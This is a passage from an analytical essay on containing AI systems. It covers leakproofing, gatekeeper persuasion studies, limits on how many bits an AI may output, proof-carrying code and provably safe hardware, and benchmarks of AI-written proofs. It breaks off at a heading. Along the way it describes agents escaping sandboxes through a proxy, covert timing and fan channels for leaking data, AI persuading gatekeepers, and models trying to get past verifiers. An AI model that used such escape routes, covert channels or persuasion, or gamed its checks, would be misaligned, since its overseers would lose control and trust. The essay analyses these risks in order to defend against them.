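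Isolation can also keep secrets from the agent, which can ask the Airlock to send the passport but never sees its contents. Outsiders can observe other things the agent controls, and it could use these to leak information. For example, if it can choose any whole number of euros up to 2,000 for a booking, the amount alone can carry almost 11 bits. But the agent can't encode a passport number it doesn't know. So a system can protect a secret from an AI without blocking its outgoing channels, as long as the AI doesn't need to read the secret. This doesn't protect anything the AI already knows or can work out for itself.

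The hotel ratings show a limit of the method. No formula can determine whether a hotel is pleasant, so the contract uses an AI model with a fixed prompt as an "expert" and treats its verdict as true. The theorem guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7. If fake reviews lead the expert to give an unpleasant hotel that rating, the agent can still prove that the booking complies. Ciliberto and colleagues' construction also covers only one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet address a group of agents that cooperate through a shared service.

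### The scientists' call for disconnection

The simplest exit policy is to disconnect a model from the internet. On 13 October 2026, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), signed by scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked organisations that develop, deploy or test models with strong hacking skills to adopt high-assurance containment immediately and to "initially default to airgapping" them. It also calls for an international body to set standards for models that need more access, and for developers to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public. An early copy lists 420 signatories, and Infocom later counted 499.

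Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential risk. The signatories accept that stronger sandboxes could have prevented the incidents, but they also want more research on making models behave predictably.

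If OpenAI had given the agents a local store of packages and no route to the internet, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face by hijacking the proxy. They could still have used the proxy to exchange messages, since that needed only a shared machine.

The recommendation alone would have changed little for Anthropic, because the environments were already supposed to be disconnected, and someone also had to check that they were. The letter's proposal on reporting seems more useful here, since Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed its records after another company's disclosure.

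The signatories don't suggest keeping every AI offline. For connected models, they want developers to balance the range of permitted actions against "our currently limited ability to predict" what a model will do. An agent that books travel or fixes a live website needs a connection, so for these systems the proofs about actions are more relevant than an airgap. A disconnected model still has one exit, because someone has to read its results or copy them to another machine.

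## Leakproofing and the people who read the output

Suppose an operator has satisfied the theorem, hardware, coverage and policy premises. The AI runs on a disconnected machine, and only text for a person to read leaves it. Whether the AI can still do harm depends on the text's content and how the reader acts on it, which is what the harmlessness premise is about.

### A world that nothing leaks out of

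The philosopher David Chalmers called the ideal of perfect containment a "leakproof singularity". A singularity here is a runaway process in which AI systems design more intelligent successors, which then do the same. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about one of his talks, Chalmers proposed running this process inside a simulated world that humans create and monitor. He thought simulated evolution was both the most plausible and the safest route to such systems. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave their simulated world.

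Chalmers concluded in 2010 that a fully leakproof system was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful to its makers only if it affects them somehow. At the very least they have to look at it, and as soon as they do, information leaves the simulated world. Under strict noninterference they would see no trace of what the AI did, so running it would teach them nothing.

Observing the AI is risky because its observers can also let it out. Chalmers assumed that they would be able to connect it to the internet or give it a body, since many of the benefits would come from doing so. An AI that could talk to them might promise to cure diseases or end poverty. One that couldn't talk, but had read enough human writing to model its observers, might behave in whatever way would get it released. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. He thought the makers should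 not communicate with the AI or tell it anything about people, and should keep quirks out of the simulated world, because a quirk might reveal something about its designers.

Even then, he expected a superintelligence to get out if it wanted to. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the systems would be less capable, because he thought they were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body.

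Chalmers claims that a useful AI must let some information out, which is close to a logical truth. He also claims that any such leak is enough for an escape. This is a much bolder claim, because it assumes that some output would make the observers open the box. That assumption is plausible if they watch a rich simulation for years, but much less so if they only ever see one "yes" or "no".

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into a security problem. He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment where it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from a "confinement authority". He took both kinds of channel from Lampson. Under this definition, as with containment, an answer the authority asked for is not a leak, whatever its effect on the reader.

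### Influence that needs no escape

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines question-answering oracles like Kumar's. The three philosophers thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, mentions traps, social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security) and people becoming dependent on the oracle. It also calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That seems right when the AI and its owners are the same, since an unrestricted AI could give the same answers and do other things too. It may not be right in practice if owners trust an oracle with questions they would never have put to an unrestricted AI.

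An isolated AI can affect the world in at least four ways. The most discussed is persuasion, in which the AI's writing leads the reader to believe or do something.

The AI can also affect the outside world through code and designs. A reader who is immune to persuasion may still install a program the AI wrote, and the AI then affects every machine that runs it. Testing can catch only faults that appear during the tests. A program that behaves normally until a certain date passes every test that ends before then, and a two-year drug trial can't detect a harm that takes ten years to develop.

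Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose an AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If depositors hear a figure below 50%, or no forecast at all, they stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If they hear 50% or more, they panic and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate. An operator who asks only for accuracy would have to accept either one, but the AI's choice between them largely determines whether there is a run.

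Armstrong's scheme, which Kumar used in his toy oracle, removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. The AI earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads, and if nobody reads the forecast, only "5%" is accurate. The scheme doesn't prove that an AI trained this way will care only about the reward.

Finally, a boxed AI can unintentionally give its owners reasons to open the box. If it designs good experiments but people need a week to carry out each one by hand, the owners have a reason to connect it to the laboratory equipment. They have another reason to open the box if a rival's AI has live data and theirs does not. Anthropic followed this pattern, without needing to be manipulated, when it gave Claude access that the company would have refused a year earlier.

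There may well be other routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, warns in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a superintelligence will look for ways to reach its goals that its makers didn't have in mind. This is a good reason to distrust any list of possible harms, including the one above. It is a weaker objection to limiting how much the AI can say, because such a limit doesn't depend on guessing how the AI would use its words.

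### Playing the AI in the box

Yudkowsky tried to test persuasion directly in 2002. He played a boxed AI in a typed conversation, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money for its release. The first two gatekeepers had been sure that no AI could persuade them, and both let it out. He later played three more games against people who had put up thousands of dollars, and he stopped after winning one and losing two.

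Five games, three of them wins, are too few to estimate precisely how often such an attempt would succeed. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, even assuming that the volunteers resembled real gatekeepers. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what persuaded the losing gatekeepers or whether it would work on someone else. Everyone involved knew it was a game and that losing would not release a real AI.

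The games show that at least some people who sincerely believed they could not be persuaded were wrong, even against a human opponent. But two gatekeepers held out with their own money at stake, so the games don't support the idea that anyone will give in to a clever enough argument.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about persuasion. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers published their plans for each experiment before collecting the data.

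In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten policy positions and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them, and the best performer won £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it. The figure for the coached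 debaters compares them with the AI systems in their own experiment.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

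Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

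The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the more factual claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved. Accuracy appeared to matter little, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner's claims were false.

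So operators can reduce an AI's influence by keeping its answers short and slow. But the restricted AI still did as well as champion debaters who had trained against it, and it needed only about 350 words, in six or seven replies of about 55 words each. A slow timing channel could leak a one-page message of about that length in hours.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But lasting persuasion matters less for containment than for politics, because containment fails if a gatekeeper gives in even once.

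### How a gatekeeper differs from a survey participant

The study measured how far ordinary people changed their minds when they had little reason not to. Nobody had trained them to resist persuasion or warned them that their partner might try to manipulate them, and they lost nothing by being convinced, apart from a few pence in the last experiment. A 13-point shift in average opinion about a policy doesn't show how often a trained operator would break a rule and connect a cable.

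Operators can also limit what the AI could gain by persuading someone. They can withhold the power to release the AI from the person who reads its answers, and they can require two people to agree to a release. If each had a 1% chance of giving in, and the chances were independent, both would give in once in 10,000 attempts. The chances will not be independent if both people read the same argument, so the second person should probably not read the AI's output.

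Other differences favour the AI. A gatekeeper might work with it for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Their systems followed a general instruction to provide information, whereas a contained AI could learn what moves one particular person. Knowing that the writer is an AI may not protect the reader much, since earlier research they cite found labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

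Small risks also add up. If 100 gatekeepers work every day for a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in on any given day, the chance that at least one gives in during the year is about 97%. To learn whether the true daily risk is higher or lower, researchers would need a different experiment, in which trained staff know what is coming, earn money by refusing, and face a capable model for weeks.

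### Answers that a machine can check

One reply is to ask only for answers that don't require trusting their author. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true whether the author was honest, malicious or far cleverer than the reader.

The reply is strongest when nobody reads the proof. The operator writes a theorem, the AI submits a proof, and the machine prints "valid" and deletes the proof. The operator already knows what the theorem says and learns only that it is true, which leaves almost no room for persuasion. Deleting the proof also removes any information the AI could hide in its choice among correct proofs, a weakness of the formal confinement prototype. The proof checker has to withstand whatever the AI submits, but it can be small enough to verify.

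This works only for questions that someone can state precisely, such as whether a theorem is true. It doesn't work for a question like "What should our company do next year?" Questions about software fall in between. A program could meet even the strictest of Heiser's specifications for sorting and still delete files while it runs, because that specification describes only the list.

True answers can also be dangerous. Suppose the operator asks for a fast method of factorising large numbers, with a proof that it works. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on nobody having such a method, so publishing the answer would expose many secrets even if the proof were flawless and the AI cooperative. The answer would be an effect in both I and H, one the operator meant to permit but should not have. Even after the operator has checked that an answer is correct, somebody still has to judge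 whether it was wise to ask for it.

### Teaching the AI nothing about people

Another reply is to keep the AI ignorant of its readers. A system that knows only mathematics would have little idea how to manipulate anyone. This is Chalmers's rule against letting information in, applied to the training data. David Dalrymple has suggested training such a system only on data that would be just as likely in a universe where organosilicon octopuses had built the AI and atoms obeyed Bohr's outdated model.

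The test rules out many AIs, including every language model, because language models learn from human writing. An AI meant to cure cancer needs to know a lot about real chemistry and mammals, although it can probably do without politics. An AI that designs faster computer chips needs to know how current factories work and what engineers want from a chip, and it would be far more useful if it could discuss the trade-offs with them. Even a set of abstract mathematics problems reveals something about the people who chose them.

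So the reply is strongest for specialised systems trained from scratch on formal problems. These are also the systems people have the least reason to fear. The reply hardly applies to the general-purpose models that prompted the demand for containment, because their usefulness comes largely from what they know about people.

### Each bit at most doubles the risk

Yampolskiy's own protocol relies on limiting communication with the AI. He objected to open-ended questions because the AI could use its answers for social engineering. He proposed that operators ask only "safe questions", which a human could eventually answer without the AI. The possible answers should be equally likely to be correct, and a group of experts could review each question in advance. Only unintelligent programs that could not release the AI would communicate with it.

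In his example, a scientist has two equally promising cancer treatments, one of which will work, and each would take three years to develop and test. If the scientist tosses a coin, the expected delay from starting with the wrong treatment is 18 months. A reliable AI could eliminate that delay with a one-bit answer, but a malicious one could add another 18 months to it by always choosing the wrong treatment.

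The advantage of such a short answer can be stated exactly. Suppose everything the AI ever says amounts to k bits, so there are 2ᵏ possible messages. Let h(m) be the probability of disaster if the operators receive message m, and let r be the probability of disaster if they receive a message chosen at random but believe it came from the AI. Then r is the average of h(m) over all the messages, so the sum of all the h(m) is 2ᵏ × r. No single message can be more dangerous than all of them put together, and therefore

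probability of disaster with the worst message ≤ 2ᵏ × r.

Each extra bit at most doubles the risk. This limit holds however intelligent the AI is, whatever route it plans to use, and even if each question depends on the previous answers. It therefore covers the unforeseen pathways Yudkowsky warned about.

But this protection runs out quickly. Suppose random answers would lead to disaster once in a billion times. One bit raises that to at most two in a billion, and 20 bits to about one in a thousand. After 30 bits the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The 350 words that matched a champion debater contain far more than 30 bits. An operator who wants this protection has to count bits over the whole life of the project, including unintended ones. Even with time protection, a timing channel like the one Ge and colleagues measured could leak 30 bits in under two minutes. In *The AI containment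 problem*, Yampolskiy mentions that an AI in control of its processor's cooling fan could also use it to send messages in Morse code.

An AI can also defeat the protocol while following it, just by answering correctly. If it gets 20 safe questions right in a row, its operators will begin to trust it and may start asking open-ended questions. Random answers would all be right about once in a million tries, so r may be tiny for the outcome "the operators drop the restrictions".

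Yampolskiy considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes the restrictions in his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In later work, he writes that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations but that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases.

A little more time is most useful to people who want to test an AI before using it. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Yampolskiy start from this need and point out that testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), with human-level or greater intelligence, may itself be unsafe. Their follow-up guidelines (2017) aim for a "certain level of safety", well short of proof, against leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks from inside the container.

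Testing needs less output than most other uses, because a program can score the answers and then delete them. But while testers who see only "passed" or "failed" are safe from persuasion, they can't find out why a system failed, or whether it passed for the right reasons, without reading what it wrote. And when the purpose of the test is to decide whether to release the AI, a one-bit "passed" is enough to get it released.

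## Provably safe systems and the machines an AI could attack

Containing an AI does not strengthen the systems outside its container. OpenAI's agents had to escape their own environment and then break into Hugging Face, so better defences at either end might have stopped them. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who runs Beneficial AI Research, propose securing both ends by requiring proofs for AI programs, the chips they run on, and any machine that an AI or its user could turn into a weapon.

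Earlier that year, in his talk *Provably Safe AGI* (2023), Omohundro called current methods of aligning AI with human wishes important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees.

### Four premises

The argument for demanding proof has four premises:

1. A powerful enough adversary will find any flaw that exists.
2. Only a proof can rule flaws out.
3. AI will soon be able to write the proofs.
4. Checking a proof is cheap and requires no trust in its author.

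The first is a sensible assumption for a security engineer to plan around, and it looks less paranoid than it did in 2023 now that agents have found unknown flaws in OpenAI's package proxy. But taken literally, it is too strong. Every file encrypted with a 256-bit key has an input that opens it, the key, but a random guess has only a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. As far as anyone knows, intelligence doesn't improve those odds much if the cipher is well designed.

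For the second premise, Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from some axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. They infer that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail. This is correct for a fully described machine, but a proof may exist that nobody can find, since a device with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states. If the description of a physical machine is incomplete, the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the description, which may not be ours.

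Peter McCluskey raises a related problem in *Provably safe AI*, a sympathetic review of the paper. He expects people to ask for properties that don't exactly match what they need. If they ask for more than they need, the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

The fourth premise is the most secure. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker about 300 lines long. Omohundro says in a reply to McCluskey that a similar program checks all 40,000 of Metamath's theorems in a few seconds. So people have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

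The third premise is a forecast, and three years of evidence now bear on it.

### How a machine would check before acting

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the software. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for modest guarantees, such as ensuring that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to entire AI systems. Humans would write the specification with AI assistance, and AI would discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof.

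They expect the finished code to be ordinary software rather than a neural network, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. A network would learn the task, and another AI would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it in that form. Tegmark (2023) gave a small example in a conference talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers.

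Binary addition has a short, well-known algorithm, but nobody knows whether short algorithms exist for most of what a frontier model does. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He supported this by pointing out that cats can't write code, while people can express a modest fraction of what they know as code.

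Software checks alone would not stop someone from running unproven code on another machine. The proposal therefore adds provably compliant hardware, which operates only as a "provable contract" permits. The contract is a formal rule, and secure hardware checks each proposed action against it before the device acts. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock does much the same for a software agent. "Meta-contracts" would set the rules for creating and changing contracts, such as a voting procedure.

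Suppose a drone's contract requires it to stay inside a fence, and its designers assume it can always slow down by at least 5 metres per second every second. From a speed of v, it then needs at most v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. Before an AI pilot can fly the drone straight at the fence at that speed, it must prove that the fence is more than 40 metres ahead. From 35 metres away it can't prove this, so the drone doesn't carry out the command, regardless of why the AI gave it.

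If a damaged rotor reduces the drone's braking to 4 metres per second every second, stopping takes 50 metres. A drone that was 45 metres from the fence will then cross it, even though its proof is valid. Omohundro acknowledges this kind of failure in the comments on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a 2024 list of ideas by him and Ben Goldhaber. He notes that an adversary could tamper with the manufacture of steel beams and so invalidate an engineer's assumptions about them. He proposes including such vulnerabilities in the formal model, but this makes the model larger and harder to check against reality.

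The drone's owner might also try to open it and bypass the checker. Omohundro and Tegmark would therefore fit sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. They acknowledge that attackers could use this defence to disable equipment. That may be tolerable for a drone, but an attacker could trigger the same defence to shut down a power station.

### The engineered virus

Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it with drones and then spreads propaganda. They want a check at each of these stages.

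| Machine or service | What it would require before acting |
|---|---|
| Biochemical design AI | Proof that the design is safe for humans |
| GPUs (AI chips) in data centres | Certification that the AI program is safe |
| Chip factories | Provable safety checks before they sell GPUs |
| DNA synthesis machines | Proof of safety |
| Drones | Proof that the flight is safe |
| Social media | Proof that an account belongs to a human |

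The attack needs several of these machines in turn, so a single check that no attacker can avoid would stop it, even if most of the others failed. The checks are not equally useful, however. The one on social media comes after the attack, and the rule for drones is far easier to write down than the rule for DNA.

This plan can help with the harmlessness premise, which a separation kernel does not address. In the containment argument, a kernel limits E, the set of effects the AI has, while safer machines shrink H, the set of harmful effects. If an AI persuades a technician to start a dangerous job but the machine doesn't run it, the AI's message has done no damage.

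But shrinking H this way requires the right specification for every machine. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. An AI that talks an employee into revealing a password would meet that specification, because it would have valid credentials. They also mention that the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code could have been valid throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

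### While most machines don't comply

A secure container protects everyone from the AI inside it, even if no other machine has changed. Proofs about the machines an AI could attack protect only the machines they cover, and how much it helps to cover only some machines depends on what the attacker needs.

Verifying only some machines can still limit the damage when each one is a separate target. If half of a country's dams have verified control systems, an attacker can flood only the valleys below the other half. Partial compliance helps less when any machine of a given type would serve the attacker's purpose. If 99% of 1,000 DNA synthesis machines comply, 10 do not, and the attacker needs only one. GPUs are similar, although an attacker may need thousands of them. Near-universal compliance could make the remaining machines easier to watch, but it would not give the guarantee that Tegmark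 and Omohundro seek.

They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to GPUs and the factories and supply chains that produce them. Nuclear weapons can be protected gradually, since each launch system that becomes harder to hijack is a gain. The rules for GPUs depend much more on everyone taking part.

McCluskey noticed a further difficulty with GPUs. If the hardware runs only programs with safety proofs, nobody can train a new neural network on it, because training means running the network before anyone has proved anything about it. He suggests that a solution may be to prove that nothing about the network can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. That would require verified containment, so the proposal still depends on containing systems that nobody yet understands.

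### Who would enforce it

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug regulation. A company must satisfy experts at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug, and an AI developer would have to prove that its system meets standards set by society. The law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to block code that lacks such a proof. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

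Drug regulators can inspect a factory and seize its products, but they have no power over a country that rejects their rules. Omohundro and Goldhaber use this problem to argue against pausing AI development, since China or another country could gain an advantage by continuing. The problem also applies to restrictions on GPUs, which burden whoever adopts them while competitors carry on. Protecting targets avoids it, because a country that secures its own power grid benefits whether or not other countries secure theirs. I expect governments to adopt that part of the plan first.

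In a 2025 essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro concedes that people with untracked computers can run and modify whatever models they like. Meta had reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models. But he argues that the harm generally comes from what a model does in the physical and social world, so checks can be placed on those actions. For example, cloud providers, drone makers and social networks could block AI systems that lack a reliable record of their origin, and provable contracts could stop harmful actions in advance. Standards agencies such as NIST in the US could write contracts for many companies to share. He adds that all this would have to fit into existing contract law.

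Moving the checks from the computer to the action makes the proposal less dependent on controlling every GPU, but it doesn't address the ten DNA synthesis machines.

Omohundro suspects that the big changes won't happen until AI causes disasters, so he wants plans ready beforehand. The break-ins of 2026 were a modest test of his suspicion. The scientists' letter that followed asked for airgaps and high-assurance containment, but not for machines that check proofs.

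The opposite danger is that enforcement works too well. Whoever controls the meta-contracts could decide what every powerful machine in the world may do. *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), a two-hour interview from the Future of Life Institute, covers the risk of totalitarianism in about two and a half minutes, and the subject deserves more time.

### Hatfield-Dodds's three targets

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers to test Python programs on automatically generated inputs. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks many AI safety papers claim too much for it. He criticizes three kinds of proposal.

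The first is to prove things about a model's weights. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He says proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers are irrelevant, because rounding can change what the model does.

In the comments on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't need exact values. It can track a range that is certain to contain each value, and show that the final range avoids anything unsafe. But ranges can widen quickly. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated numbers calculates a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. Another commenter argued that in a real language model such errors would grow until the range was too wide to be useful.

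Omohundro pointed to methods that track the connections between values, but he accepted that bounding a large network's behaviour might not be fruitful. He would rather have the AI write a simpler program and prove that program safe. So Hatfield-Dodds's first objection is right, but it does little to weaken a plan that avoids neural networks in the finished system.

His second criticism is of proofs about the outside world, especially the demand that DNA synthesis machines prove their products harmless. He says this asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof would also require quantum chemistry. He thinks such proposals mostly move the problem, because someone must still show that the mathematical description matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats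 and working out whether each is real.

This objection seems to me decisive against the demand as Tegmark and Omohundro wrote it. If nobody can prove any sequence harmless, a machine that requires such a proof will make nothing, and the rule amounts to a ban on synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point with an exercise in writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a researcher who tries to make DNA synthesis safer.

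Omohundro makes a more modest proposal in his replies to *Provably safe AI*. He says that coarse constraints are enough to prevent the very worst outcomes, and that the first contracts would probably be digital versions of rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. A machine could check that a customer has a licence and that an order has the required approvals. That would be useful, but it would prove only that the order follows the rules, and a dangerous design that the rules don't cover would still pass.

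Even a simple concept like "dog" can resist formal definition, and "virus", "terrorist" and "help" are harder to define. One commenter on McCluskey's review asks for a mathematical function that takes the pixels of an image and gives the probability that it shows a dog. The best anyone can do is train a neural network and treat whatever it computes as the definition, which means trusting the network.

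Some people also reject the demand for proof even though they fear AI far more than Hatfield-Dodds appears to. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, answers "No", because a proof about the real world can fail when people are wrong about how the world works. It gives Rowhammer as an example. Omohundro would respond by modelling the physics of the memory chip and having AI generate only programs that provably avoid the dangerous access patterns. This could work for patterns that the model captures.

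Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is to the plan to build verified tools instead of general AI. He broadly favours the tools but doubts that hand-written or generated software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also does not expect tools to remain tools, because someone can turn one into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it answer in commands for a robot, and running the whole thing in a loop.

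Provable contracts partly address the loop, since a compliant robot would check each command regardless of what produced it. They don't address competition. If the verified version of a product is slower or less capable, companies will want to sell the unverified one, which again raises the question of enforcement.

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification research as part of a portfolio that also includes testing and experiments, or "whatever actually works in practice". He regards safety as a property of an entire system, including the people and institutions around it.

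### A bet about a lock

The eighth project on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Omohundro suggested physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that decides whether the key is correct, because lockpickers exploit the way ordinary locks combine the two.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it, staking up to $10,000 at odds of ten to one. A supporter of the approach accepted. The bet resolves at the end of 2026, and the terms require at least three working copies of the lock. About six months in, the supporter put his own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

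That is better evidence about effort than about whether such a lock is possible. In the discussion of the terms, commenters immediately asked whether an electronic key with adjustable teeth would count as a pick, and whether a robot arm that took the real key from its owner's pocket would. Omohundro accepts that a security claim always concerns a specified class of attackers, and commenters were already arguing over that class for a lock before anyone had designed one.

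### How the forecast has held up

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI did not yet have all the abilities they needed but that trends suggested it soon would. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, measured how often AI models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They tested the models in the languages Dafny and Lean, and in Rust using the tool Verus.

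The figures Tegmark quotes in his 2025 talk, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single models did noticeably worse. In his best-known comparison, success at the easier job of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs rose "from 68% to 96%" in about a year, but the 68% is one model's score and the 96% again combines all the models. The best single model scored 89%, which is still fast progress.

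Most of those tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested newer models on classical algorithms, using the same specification for each problem in all three languages. The table compares the results.

| Language | 2025 benchmark, any of nine models | 2025 benchmark, best single model | AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% | 40% | 43% |
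| Verus | 44% | 31% | 25% | 12% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% | 8% | 12% |

The problems were harder, so the lower scores don't mean that models got worse, but they do show how much a success rate depends on the choice of problems. *AlgoVeri* also reports that models often tried to get past the verifier without following the instructions. *AxDafny* (June 2026) still verified only 28% of the hardest programs in a set based on competition problems.

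Results on larger systems changed quickly during 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on a typical theorem from seL4, and both failed after about a minute of reasoning. But a single short attempt is a poor guide to what an AI can do with feedback from a proof checker. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) described an agent that could retry each proof up to thirty times, using the checker's error messages. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, an expert-level library for verifying software, with no human help. Iris is public, so the underlying model may have been trained on human proofs of the same lemmas.

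The verification of xv6 in September is harder to attribute to copying, because much of the proof had no precedent. However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper.

Tegmark and Omohundro were substantially right about proof-writing, and sooner than many people in formal methods would have guessed. Omohundro was too optimistic about what would follow. In his and Goldhaber's "potential positive scenario", groups built a verification model in 2025, and the world's software vulnerabilities then rapidly disappeared. In 2026, AI agents were still finding new flaws in a package proxy. Tegmark's collaborators are working on a single messaging app, Signal.

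Successful proofs also don't always prove what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications too weak and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. The programs were short, and a person could find the mistakes by reading the specifications.

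## Guaranteed safe AI and proofs about effects on the world

A separation theorem can limit what leaves an AI's partition, but it doesn't cover what the output will do outside the machine, which people have to judge for themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes supporting that judgement with a proof. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro are among its 17 authors.

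They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which takes three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world outside.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

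Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's outputs to its inputs. It could show that the software in an insulin pump never commands more than 5 units an hour. Whether that dose would harm a patient depends on the patient's body, so a proof about harm needs a model of the body too.

In the containment argument, a kernel proof limits only E, the set of the AI's effects. A guaranteed safe system would come with a direct limit on the probability that any of those effects is in H, the set of harmful effects.

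Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing can't provide them. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that failed once every million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only under the conditions of the test, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

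### Levels of rigour

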